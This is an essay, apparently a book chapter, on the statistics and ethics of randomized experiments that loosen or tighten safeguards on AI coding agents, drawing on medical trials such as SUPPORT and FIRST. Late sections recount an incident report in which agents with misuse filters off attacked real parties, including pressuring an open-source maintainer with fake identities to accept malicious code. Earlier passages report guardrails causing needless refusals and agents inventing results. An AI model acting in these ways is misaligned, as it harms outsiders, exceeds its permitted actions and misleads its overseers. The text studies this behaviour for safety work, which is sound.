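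Experiments that stop early tend to overestimate the harm, because a chance run of harms makes the lead more likely to reach the boundary. If the lead had reached 32 in week 2, the estimated harm rate of marginal actions would have been 1.8%, even if the true rate was 1%. If harms cluster, the operator has to adapt the rule, for example by using an account-level standard error.

An *always-valid* boundary allows any number of looks at any time. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed such tests for online experiments, where people watch a dashboard and stop when they like the result. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe how Adobe built a related method into its commercial testing service. For the example above, let x be the number of harms in the looser arm, and let C(n, x) be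 the number of ways to choose x items from n. The operator calculates

R = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) · C(n, x)]

after each harm and stops when R reaches 20 with the looser arm ahead. If the arms are equally safe, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the experiment runs. The disadvantage is lower power. After 329 harms, the looser arm would need a lead of about 61 instead of 36.

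### Severe events and who sees the data

No statistical boundary is suitable for a catastrophic leak. A single leak in the whole experiment has an even chance of falling in the looser arm when the arms are equally safe, so a statistical test would not give grounds for stopping. The operator should still pause the looser arm and find out whether a marginal action caused the leak. Medical trials leave room for such judgement. The protocol for one trial of drugs to prevent blood clots allows the monitoring committee to recommend stopping for safety at any time without a statistical criterion (*Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*).

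Researchers who stop at the first severe event will learn very little about how often such events happen. If the first one comes on the 3,000th release, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 120,000 to one in 800.

Someone has to compare the arms during the experiment, but it shouldn't be the people running it. A product team that wants fewer denials may explain away early harms, and a security team that sees those harms may quietly tighten the looser configuration. In *The coArtHA trial*, a study of blood pressure treatment, only an independent committee sees the unblinded data. Under the analysis plan in *The effect of tranexamic acid on the risk of death and hysterectomy*, a committee reveals interim results to the trial's leaders only if it has proof beyond reasonable doubt that the treatment helps or harms and expects the results to change medical practice substantially.

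An operator could form a similar board from people outside the product and security teams, including a statistician with no other role in the experiment. The board can't review every interim analysis in person. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)* describes a trial whose board meets once a year, but an agent deployment may run 100,000 actions in a week. Software should check the boundary daily and automatically pause the looser arm if the results cross it, and the board should decide whether to restart it.

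### Keeping outsiders from finding the looser arm

An attacker who can tell which accounts have looser rules may concentrate on them. This puts those accounts' users at greater risk and biases the estimate, because the looser arm faces more attacks than the stricter one. The operator should keep the assignments, thresholds and dates secret, and ensure that outsiders can't infer an account's arm from its behavior.

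It should also change the assignments from time to time, in case some become known. Changing the experiment name in the hash function reassigns every account at once, and the analyst can treat each period as a separate block. More frequent changes give attackers less time to use what they have learned, but make carryover worse and hide effects that take longer than one period to develop. Even with perfect secrecy, the experiment can't show how attackers would respond after a public rollout, when they could study the looser rules for as long as they liked.

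### Running blocked actions in a copy

The operator can avoid these risks by copying the environment at each block, running the action in the copy and letting the agent continue there. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested how well reruns from saved states predict the effect of a new gate. They recorded 7,200 sessions of a coding agent in a sandbox that blocked no actions, then considered two gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. The log contained no refusals, so it couldn't show how the agent would react to one. For each session that a gate would have interrupted, they restored the state just before the first command the gate would have refused and reran the session only from that point.

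| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a blocked command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate consistent with the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate estimated with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate when the gate was actually running | 28.8% | 16.5% |

With a harm ceiling of 25%, the log alone wasn't enough to decide whether to approve either gate. The reruns and the real gates both led to rejecting the first gate and approving the second. Once the log existed, the reruns took half as many agent calls as the smallest test of the running gates that could reach those decisions.

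These gates were stricter than the logged system. Zhao, Xu and colleagues say an operator testing a looser safeguard also needs reruns or bounds, unless the log contains similar cases.

From the same saved state, the operator can run an action in one copy and block it in another. This gives an estimate of both Y(0) and Y(1) for a single action, which no live experiment can do. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses such paired reruns to find the causes of agent failures. One run replaces a suspect action and the other repeats it. Both use the same restoring procedure, so any effect of restoring is present in both. The method checks that every earlier observation is identical byte for byte. It relies on a deterministic environment, and a company's systems are rarely that predictable.

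The copy also has to include everything that affects the agent. In one test by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, a second agent took over a first agent's workspace. Harm occurred in 11.5% of the actual handovers. Reruns from the saved workspace predicted about 11.8%, but runs from a clean workspace predicted 17.8%. If the harm rate in the reruns is off by up to γ, the overall estimate is off by up to γ times the share of sessions the reruns cover. For the second gate, an error of ten percentage points in the reruns would shift the overall estimate by about four points.

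A blocked action's consequences may appear several steps later, so running only that action can miss them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested each action in a sandbox before letting an agent proceed. For one model, this raised a safety score from 76.8 to 84.7 out of 100, but violations still occurred later in the sessions. Using a model's predictions without sandbox testing gave a similar score of 85.1.

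Reruns can show that an alarming command does nothing. *Lumen-bench* (2026) describes an agent that filters job candidates by a field that no record contains. But the harm rates in *AGENT-RISK* count violations of a declared policy, and even the real gates ran in a sandbox. The close match shows that restored runs behave like ordinary sandbox runs, but not how well a sandbox represents a company.

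### Paired runs and silent checks on benchmarks

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) ran Claude Code on each of 100 coding tasks three times with a guardrail and three times without. The guardrail consists of written instructions for the agent and doesn't block actions itself. Reviewers judged its effect in each of the 300 guarded runs.

| Effect of the guardrail | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
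| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost with no gain in safety | 25 |
| Less safe | 7 |

The 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects show that a guardrail can improve or worsen what an agent does. We can't predict from them how often it would help in practice, because every task contained a deliberate problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. If one real task in 50 had such a problem and the guardrail worked equally well, it would make fewer than one task in 100 safer. It might also cause needless refusals in the other 49, but the study didn't test tasks without a deliberate problem. The reviewers could see which runs had the guardrail, and they counted behavior such as inventing a result as abnormal whether or not it did any damage.

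A benchmark can also show how often a rule would block an action. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, ran agents on simulated airline, car and hospital tasks and recorded every rule violation without stopping it. Between 20% and 78% of runs contained at least one. When a check needed a detail that the agent's command didn't include, such as the customer's identity, the researchers rolled the session back, asked the model to repeat the command with that detail, and then resumed with the original command. If the model didn't reproduce the command after several attempts, they marked the result as unknown, which happened in up to 10% of runs.

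An operator can use such counts to estimate the first stage of a planned experiment, at least if its own tasks resemble the benchmark. It can't use them to estimate damage, because canceling the wrong flight in a simulated database harms nobody. On live traffic, recording violations without stopping them is unsafe, because every action the safeguard would have blocked then runs.

### Planted prompts, expert grading and overrides

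Planted dangerous prompts, like those in Anthropic's tester study, measure how many dangerous commands approvers catch, but not how often real agents attempt such commands or what the commands would do.

Experts can grade real blocked actions instead, for example by judging whether a deletion would have destroyed unmerged work. The AgentGuard reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 for the runs and 0.81 for the guardrail's effects (kappa measures agreement, and 1 is perfect). But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because graders who share a mistaken belief about backups will all make the same error. The operator can test graders by mixing in allowed actions whose outcomes it knows. If only 8% of the allowed actions they call dangerous did any harm, their ratings greatly overstate damage. The percentage may be higher for blocked actions, since something about them triggered the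 safeguard.

Accurate judgements of single actions may not predict how sessions end. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a guardrail model's verdicts matched human labels on 79.9% of 324 actions. On 45 full computer tasks, the same guardrail reduced the number that an agent completed unsafely only from 17 to 15. Of the other two, the agent completed one safely and the guardrail stopped one before completion. The guardrail also stopped a task that the agent had completed safely without it. It did worse on actions from this kind of task, where the danger depends on details such as which files need protecting.

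Overrides show the real outcomes of some blocked actions without the operator deliberately releasing any. When a user retries a blocked action with manual approval, the operator can follow it for 60 days like any other action. Suppose users override 3,000 of 20,000 blocks and six of those actions do harm. If all 20,000 had run, between six and 17,006 would have done harm. If the operator assumes that users override the safer actions, the rest are at least as dangerous on average, and the lower limit rises to 40. That assumption fails if people mostly override when they are in a hurry. The operator should also ask users what happened after a sample of the other blocks, since some may have run the command by hand.

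### What only live release can show

These methods can estimate how often agents attempt risky actions, how many the safeguard catches, and what the actions do to copied files. Their main limitation is that they can't estimate how often a risky action causes damage in a real company. That depends on whether a backup works, whether a leaked key is still valid, and whether a colleague notices a missing branch in time. An operator could build these conditions into a sandbox, but would have to supply the probabilities, which are what it wants to learn.

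In the invented example, reruns and expert grading might show that 800 of the 8,000 marginal actions break a rule. If one violation in ten causes harm, the stricter setting prevents 80 harms and takes up five hours of work for each. If only one in 100 does, it prevents eight harms and takes up 50 hours for each. Five hours per harm could easily justify the stricter setting and 50 probably wouldn't, but the reruns and grades would be the same in both cases.

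Only live use shows how people respond over weeks, such as whether users start avoiding the safeguard or colleagues start keeping more backups. For irreversible actions, the experiment does not measure even the rate of actual damage, because the operator has excluded them from release.

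## Whether it is acceptable to run the looser arm knowingly

Exclusions, harm caps and monitoring boards reduce the harm from the looser arm but don't eliminate it. At the invented example's rates, a company with 550 users who each run 400 gated actions a week would put about 2,400 actions per user through the looser arm in six weeks. That adds 0.19 harmful incidents per user, or about one for every five people in the arm. The company can calculate this before it starts, and it then chooses who goes into the arm by lottery.

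### The arguments on each side

Defenders of such an experiment can point out that people already get different levels of protection by accident, since approvers differ in leniency and users don't choose who is on duty. Random assignment gives every account the same chance of getting the looser safeguard, and everyone learns from the results. The stricter safeguard may also do nothing, or do harm by tiring approvers. People are also harmed when nobody knows which setting is better. If the stricter setting prevented no harm, it would still take up 88 hours of work a week at this company for as long as it stayed in place. If a setting is too loose, agents keep destroying work and nobody thinks to blame the setting.

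Opponents can reply that tolerating unplanned differences in strictness is not the same as creating them deliberately. A company that has never compared its approvers doesn't know whom it leaves exposed, whereas the experimenter has estimated the extra harm and gone ahead. Some of the people harmed never agreed to the risk, such as a colleague whose code branch is deleted or a customer whose records leak. The operator also has an interest in finding that looser safeguards are acceptable, because fewer blocks mean faster agents and fewer complaints.

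### When the safeguard itself did the harm

Giving premature infants generous oxygen was an untested protective measure that turned out to be dangerous. In the 1940s, doctors treating these infants began to see a new eye disease that often caused blindness, and within a few years it had affected more than 12,000 of them. *Determination Letter* (2013), from the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), recounts that researchers suspected the oxygen, which was then standard care, and in the early 1950s randomly assigned some infants to receive less. One reviewer of the first grant application warned that the trial would kill a lot of babies. Some of the older nurses agreed, and at night they secretly turned the oxygen on for infants in the low-oxygen group.

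The trials showed that infants who received less oxygen were much less likely to develop the disease. Hospitals cut back on oxygen, and the number of blind children in the United States fell by 60%. But an early study had left out deaths on the first day of life. In 1973, an influential analysis estimated that limiting oxygen may have caused 16 deaths for every child whose sight it saved.

Both sides can cite this history. Without random assignment, hospitals might have gone on blinding children with a treatment everyone believed was protecting them. But because the researchers failed to count one kind of harm, their results led hospitals into a different mistake. An operator that counts deleted files but not leaks could repeat the researchers' error.

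### Two arms within accepted practice

Half a century later, doctors still didn't know how much oxygen was best. The SUPPORT trial, which enrolled infants from 2005 to 2009, compared the lower and upper parts of the accepted range. *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2010) reports that the trial randomly assigned 1,316 infants, born after 24 to 27 weeks of pregnancy, to one of two blood oxygen targets. The researchers altered the monitors so that both targets appeared as 88% to 92%, which kept staff from knowing each infant's assignment.

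| | Lower target (85–89%) | Higher target (91–95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 654 | 662 |
| Died before leaving hospital | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe eye disease among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |
| Death or severe eye disease | 28.3% | 32.1% |

Chance could explain the difference in the combined outcome (p = 0.21). The lower target roughly halved severe eye disease but led to about one extra death for every 27 infants (p = 0.04). This finding mattered because doctors had increasingly been recommending lower targets to protect infants' eyes. A later group of trials, reported in *Oxygen saturation and outcomes in preterm infants*, also linked targets below 90% to a higher risk of death.

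In March 2013, OHRP found that the trial had broken the rules on informed consent. The consent form template mentioned a possible benefit, less eye surgery, but no specific risk from either oxygen range. It told parents that there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby" because all the treatments were standard care. The trial's investigators, the editor of the journal that published it and many ethicists defended the forms on the same grounds.

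In June 2013, HHS replied that it had never questioned the ethics of the design, only what parents were told. It also explained why a treatment within the accepted range can still add risk. One hospital in the trial normally kept infants' oxygen saturation between 88% and 94%. An infant there would rarely have been between 85% and 88% outside the trial, but had a more than 25% chance of being in that range as a participant. HHS's test is whether taking part changes a person's risk compared with not taking part.

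An operator can apply this test to the argument that leniency varies anyway. If each action already goes to the next free approver, choosing at random among the approvers on duty changes nobody's risk. But moving an account from a configuration that blocks 2.0% of its actions to one that blocks 1.2% changes the risk, even if some approver in the company is just as lenient.

The range people use in practice may also be narrower than the accepted range. Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016), in *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, compared SUPPORT's targets with published hospital practice. In a study of 14 intensive care units, every unit set its upper limit between 92% and 98%, while SUPPORT's lower target range stopped at 89%. They conclude that hospitals did not use this range outside the trial. Two of the six authors worked for Public Citizen,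 a consumer group, but anyone can check the published ranges they relied on. Similarly, an operator can't call a setting normal just because its most lenient approver sometimes blocks that little.

The regulator, HHS, paused action against the trial's lead university in 2013 while it prepared guidance on which risks such trials must disclose. HHS did not end the investigation until May 2025. In its closing letter, it mentioned only a draft of that guidance, from October 2014.

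### Equipoise, and for whom it holds

*Equipoise* is real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better. Individual experts may have firm opinions as long as the field is divided. Medical researchers commonly treat equipoise as a condition for randomizing patients, because doctors who knew that one treatment was worse could not ethically assign it at random. It was reasonable to claim that SUPPORT met this condition. *Comparative effectiveness research*, a paper on trials where experts disagree about risks, reports the argument that earlier evidence had shown no difference in survival within the accepted range. But HHS found that many doctors were worried about the lower end of that range.

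Equipoise about harm is harder to claim for a safeguard because, with nested thresholds, few experts would expect the looser arm to cause less harm. They may still disagree about whether the extra harm outweighs the benefit of interrupting less work, but the answer depends on whose interests they consider. The two arms may be about equally good for a developer, who loses time to needless blocks and loses work to bad deletions. But a stranger whose data the agent leaks gains nothing from the developer's saved time. One person may therefore get the benefit while another bears the harm, unlike in SUPPORT, where each infant stood to gain and lose from either target.

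Experts can sometimes honestly disagree about which arm causes more harm. A stricter arm can backfire by tiring approvers, as on the review desk described earlier, or by provoking workarounds from agents and users. If either is a serious possibility, even a stranger might be safer in the looser arm. An operator can't make that argument when comparing two automated thresholds for an agent that usually gives up or asks when blocked.

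The operator's plans can also count against it. A power calculation for the invented example starts from a difference of 80 harms per million actions. The operator can fairly say that this is the difference it wants to be able to detect, not a prediction. HHS did not accept a similar argument about SUPPORT. The trial's investigators and other experts had made statements about the need to detect differences in death rates of 5% or more, and HHS cited these as evidence that they were aware of the risk. Even if an operator is unsure which setting is better, it may still owe people a warning about a harm it has planned to measure.

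### Suspending a rule to test it

The FIRST trial more closely resembles loosening a safeguard, because it suspended a safety rule in one arm. In 2011, the organization that accredits US medical training capped the shifts of first-year residents (doctors in training) at 16 hours. FIRST, which ran from July 2014 to June 2015, randomly assigned 166 hospitals with surgical training programs either to keep the current rules or to drop most limits on shift length and rest. In the flexible arm, first-year residents could work 28 hours or more at a stretch, but the 80-hour weekly limit still applied. The iCOMPARE trial tested longer shifts in internal medicine.

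Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association called the trial highly unethical in a 2015 complaint, *Letter to OHRP Regarding the FIRST Trial*. They cited a study of 2,737 first-year doctors whose odds of a car crash more than doubled after long shifts, and argued that there was no equipoise about the residents' own health. They also objected that neither the residents nor their patients had consented. The ethics board at Northwestern University, which led the trial, had decided that FIRST was not research on human subjects and so didn't need its approval.

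According to the iCOMPARE trial's website, trainees would consent by completing the study's surveys. The KevinMD opinion article *Why a study of medical resident hours was unethical* (2016) points out that answering a survey isn't the same as agreeing to work longer hours. Similarly, when an employer centrally sets the safeguard on a developer's agent, her clicking through a notice doesn't mean she could have refused.

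The same article goes too far when it argues that a study designed to measure deaths cannot count as minimal risk. Researchers may count deaths to make sure they aren't causing any. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* lists a version of this question among those that still need guidance. The answer is easier for a safeguard experiment, because an operator that releases actions it normally blocks as dangerous can't describe the risk as minimal just because serious harm is rare.

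*No patient harm with longer duty hours according to FIRST trial results*, a trade press report, gives the main finding in its title. That finding matters for patients, but it doesn't address the complaint about the residents. The resident outcomes that Public Citizen lists came from a survey on topics such as training, fatigue and well-being, and they don't include car crashes. An operator could similarly show that its users were no worse off without having looked at the effects on anyone else.

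FIRST offers a good way to handle an operator's interest in the result. It was a *non-inferiority trial*, which assumes the new policy is worse by more than a set margin unless the data rule that out. The margin was 1.25 percentage points, compared with an expected rate of death or serious complications of 9.94%, so the flexible arm would pass only if the data ruled out a relative increase of more than 12.6%.

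An operator that wants an ordinary test to find no difference can make that result likely by running too small an experiment. In the invented example, the looser arm does 36% more harm, but with 110,000 actions per arm, or one week of traffic, an ordinary test would still find no significant difference about four times in five. A non-inferiority test with a 12.6% margin would wrongly pass the looser arm less than 1% of the time, so the operator would have no reason to keep the experiment small. It could still benefit from choosing a generous margin. The 12.6% margin allows 28 extra harms per million actions, and the people who might suffer them would probably choose a lower figure. Someone with no stake in the product should therefore set the margin before the experiment starts.

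The medical trials also needed outside permission. According to Public Citizen's *iCOMPARE and FIRST Trials Comparing Standard and Long Work Schedules*, neither could have gone ahead unless the accrediting organization had waived its own limits. That organization had helped fund FIRST, so it wasn't disinterested, and it later refused demands to stop the trials, according to *Doc accreditor refuses demands to stop controversial work trials*. Still, critics had an outside body to complain to, whereas an agent operator usually writes its own safeguard rules and can waive them without asking anyone.

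### People who agreed to nothing

Agent operators have some advantages over hospitals. They can restore or pay for many kinds of lost work, and they can identify which losses came from marginal actions by silently recording the stricter configuration's verdicts. An operator can therefore promise in advance to compensate anyone harmed by an action it would normally have blocked.

The company can also describe the risks much more honestly than SUPPORT's consent forms did. It could explain in a notice to users that the agent may run about eight commands in every thousand that the company now blocks, and that about one in 100 of those may do damage. Users can then make a real choice without knowing which arm they are in. The South African lender described earlier told applicants nothing about its lottery, but its looser arm gave people loans they had asked for. If users can choose, those who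 accept the risk may have better backups than those who refuse, so the trial may underestimate the harm for everyone else.

None of this protects outsiders very well. A lottery among accounts spreads risk fairly only among account holders. Someone who shares a repository with ten developers in the looser arm bears more risk than any one of them, despite never having been part of the lottery. The operator can at least identify that person, but an agent with internet access may affect people nobody had thought of.

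*Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes such a case. AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. To measure their capabilities, it gave them open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

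These runs can't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do something similar, because the task was a very hard attack and, in some runs, faulty instructions implied that the agent could not solve it within the rules. AISI also didn't compare looser settings with stricter ones. But the case shows that the risk may fall on outsiders. With the filters off, the last safeguard was a person who had not agreed to take part and did not know a test was under way. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

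It also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An operator should therefore treat its decision to run a looser arm as valid only for the agent it considered, since a new model may attempt things the old one never did.

Outsiders can't consent to an experiment they don't know about, so the defensible course is for the looser arm to allow only actions whose effects will stay among people who have agreed. An employer can accept risks to its own code, and developers can accept risks to their own time, but neither can accept risks for customers whose records are in the database. Restricting the experiment this way makes it easier to justify, but it then can't measure leaks to the outside world.

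### Adding a stricter arm instead

An operator can avoid much of the ethical problem by keeping its current safeguard as the looser arm and randomly assigning some accounts to a stricter one. Nobody then gets less protection than before, at least by design. The comparison works the same way, but the marginal actions are now those that the current safeguard allows and the stricter one blocks.

| | Loosening below current practice | Tightening above current practice |
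|---|---|---|
| Blocks per million, current setting | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Blocks per million, experimental setting | 12,000 | 28,000 |
| Marginal actions | 8,000 that the operator now blocks | 8,000 that it now allows |
| Decision the result informs | Whether to loosen | Whether to tighten |

When an operator is considering a stricter safeguard, the actions it would newly block are already running. The operator can therefore measure their gross harm by logging the stricter safeguard's verdicts without enforcing them. Random assignment is needed only to measure the net harm that blocking those actions would prevent.

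The stricter arm can also provide indirect evidence about the current threshold. Suppose 0.4% of the 8,000 newly blocked actions would do harm, so blocking them prevents 32 harms. At three minutes each, the blocks take 400 hours of work, or 12.5 hours per harm prevented. If the average harm takes 15 hours to repair, the extra blocks are worthwhile. The actions the operator already blocks have higher risk scores, so if the scores are reliable, blocking those is worthwhile too, and the operator doesn't need to test a looser setting.

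If the average harm takes six hours to repair, the stricter arm's extra blocks aren't worthwhile. That result would support the current setting, but a stricter arm can't show that the setting should be looser, because the actions already blocked may be much more dangerous than the extra ones.

A stricter arm also needs more traffic, because actions just below the threshold do less harm than those just above it. Detecting a difference of 32 harms per million would take about 3.1 million actions per arm, compared with 638,000 for the looser arm in the original example. Because a stricter arm can also backfire, the operator should monitor it as closely as a looser one.

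Whether an experiment loosens or tightens a safeguard also depends on what counts as current practice. Suppose an operator has decided to loosen the safeguard for everyone next month. If it keeps a random half of the accounts on the stricter version for another two months, those accounts get more protection than the plan would have given them, and nobody gets less. This is a good argument for the experiment if the plan is real. If hypothetical plans also counted, an operator could make any experiment look cautious by comparing it with something worse that it might have done. A decision recorded before anyone proposed the experiment would be reasonable evidence that the plan is real.

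### What people object to

An operator may well face more criticism for loosening the safeguard for half its users than for all of them. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of applying either of two untested policies to everyone but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better, even when there was no reason to prefer either policy.

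Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, attribute the result to a statistical error. In an invented example, half the participants rate policy A at 5 out of 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half do the reverse, so each policy averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment at 2, it scores below both averages and people seem to dislike experiments. But every participant rates the experiment above the policy they like least. Dietvorst and colleagues tested seven of the original nine scenarios, and the aversion disappeared in all seven once they corrected for this. In earlier work, they had concluded that people don't dislike a company's experiment more than they dislike its worst condition.

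Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* with five preregistered studies in which each participant judged both the policies and the experiment. This design avoids the problem with averages, and they still found people who approved of both policies but objected to the experiment. Some aversion to experiments therefore seems real, although the dispute leaves doubt about how common it is.

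Both sides would predict much the same opposition to loosening a safeguard. Many people will presumably object to the experiment because they find the looser arm itself unacceptable, whether or not they dislike experiments in general. Adding a stricter arm should provoke less opposition. Some people may still object, but if Meyer's group is right, their objection would not show that they find either setting unacceptable.

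Public discomfort doesn't settle whether an experiment is right. In a talk about the research, Meyer (2019) argued that organizations with captive audiences, such as health systems, businesses and schools, often have an ethical obligation to test the effects of their policies. Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of the talk suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. That is a good way to ask for consent when nobody does know. An operator that expects the looser arm to do more harm would instead have to ask whether people will accept some extra risk in exchange for faster work and better knowledge.

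### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's rules for testing AI systems in real-world conditions don't cover most coding agents. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, before release. The company needs an approved testing plan, may normally test for no more than six months, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent from participants. General coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and Article 60 doesn't cover agents already on sale. An unreleased agent that ranks job applicants could fall under both articles. Even then, the act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, so it doesn't clearly require consent from an outsider whom the agent happens to reach.

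The EU's new product liability directive is more likely to matter. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it wasn't careless, but only for certain kinds of damage to individuals, including injury and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. So a company can't claim for a lost code branch, but a person may be able to claim for family photos that an agent deleted. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A claimant could argue that the operator had a safer setting and withheld it at random, but a court would have to decide whether that made the product defective.

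The human-subjects rules that OHRP applied to SUPPORT mainly cover research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. They usually don't apply to a private company testing its own product with its own money, though they may if it works with a federally funded university. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms run experiments without asking users for consent, and that these experiments usually carry minimal risk because they mostly compare messages. An operator can't claim minimal risk when its experiment lets agents run commands it considers dangerous.

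Other obligations apply whether or not the law treats the experiment as research. Contracts with customers may promise a certain level of protection, and outside services have their own rules. In the AISI case, GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

People harmed in an experiment may also sue. In *Looney v. Moore*, families of infants in SUPPORT claimed that they had not given informed consent. A US appeals court ruled that Alabama law required them to show an actual injury caused by the treatment, which they had not done. An essay in The Hastings Center's *The SUPPORT Study Case* had already warned that an earlier ruling in the case did not vindicate the study. The trial's data pointed to about one extra death per 27 infants, but nobody could tell from the data which infants would have lived in the other arm. A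 well-run safeguard experiment may leave much less doubt about what caused an injury, because its log records each harmful action in the looser arm that the stricter configuration would have blocked.
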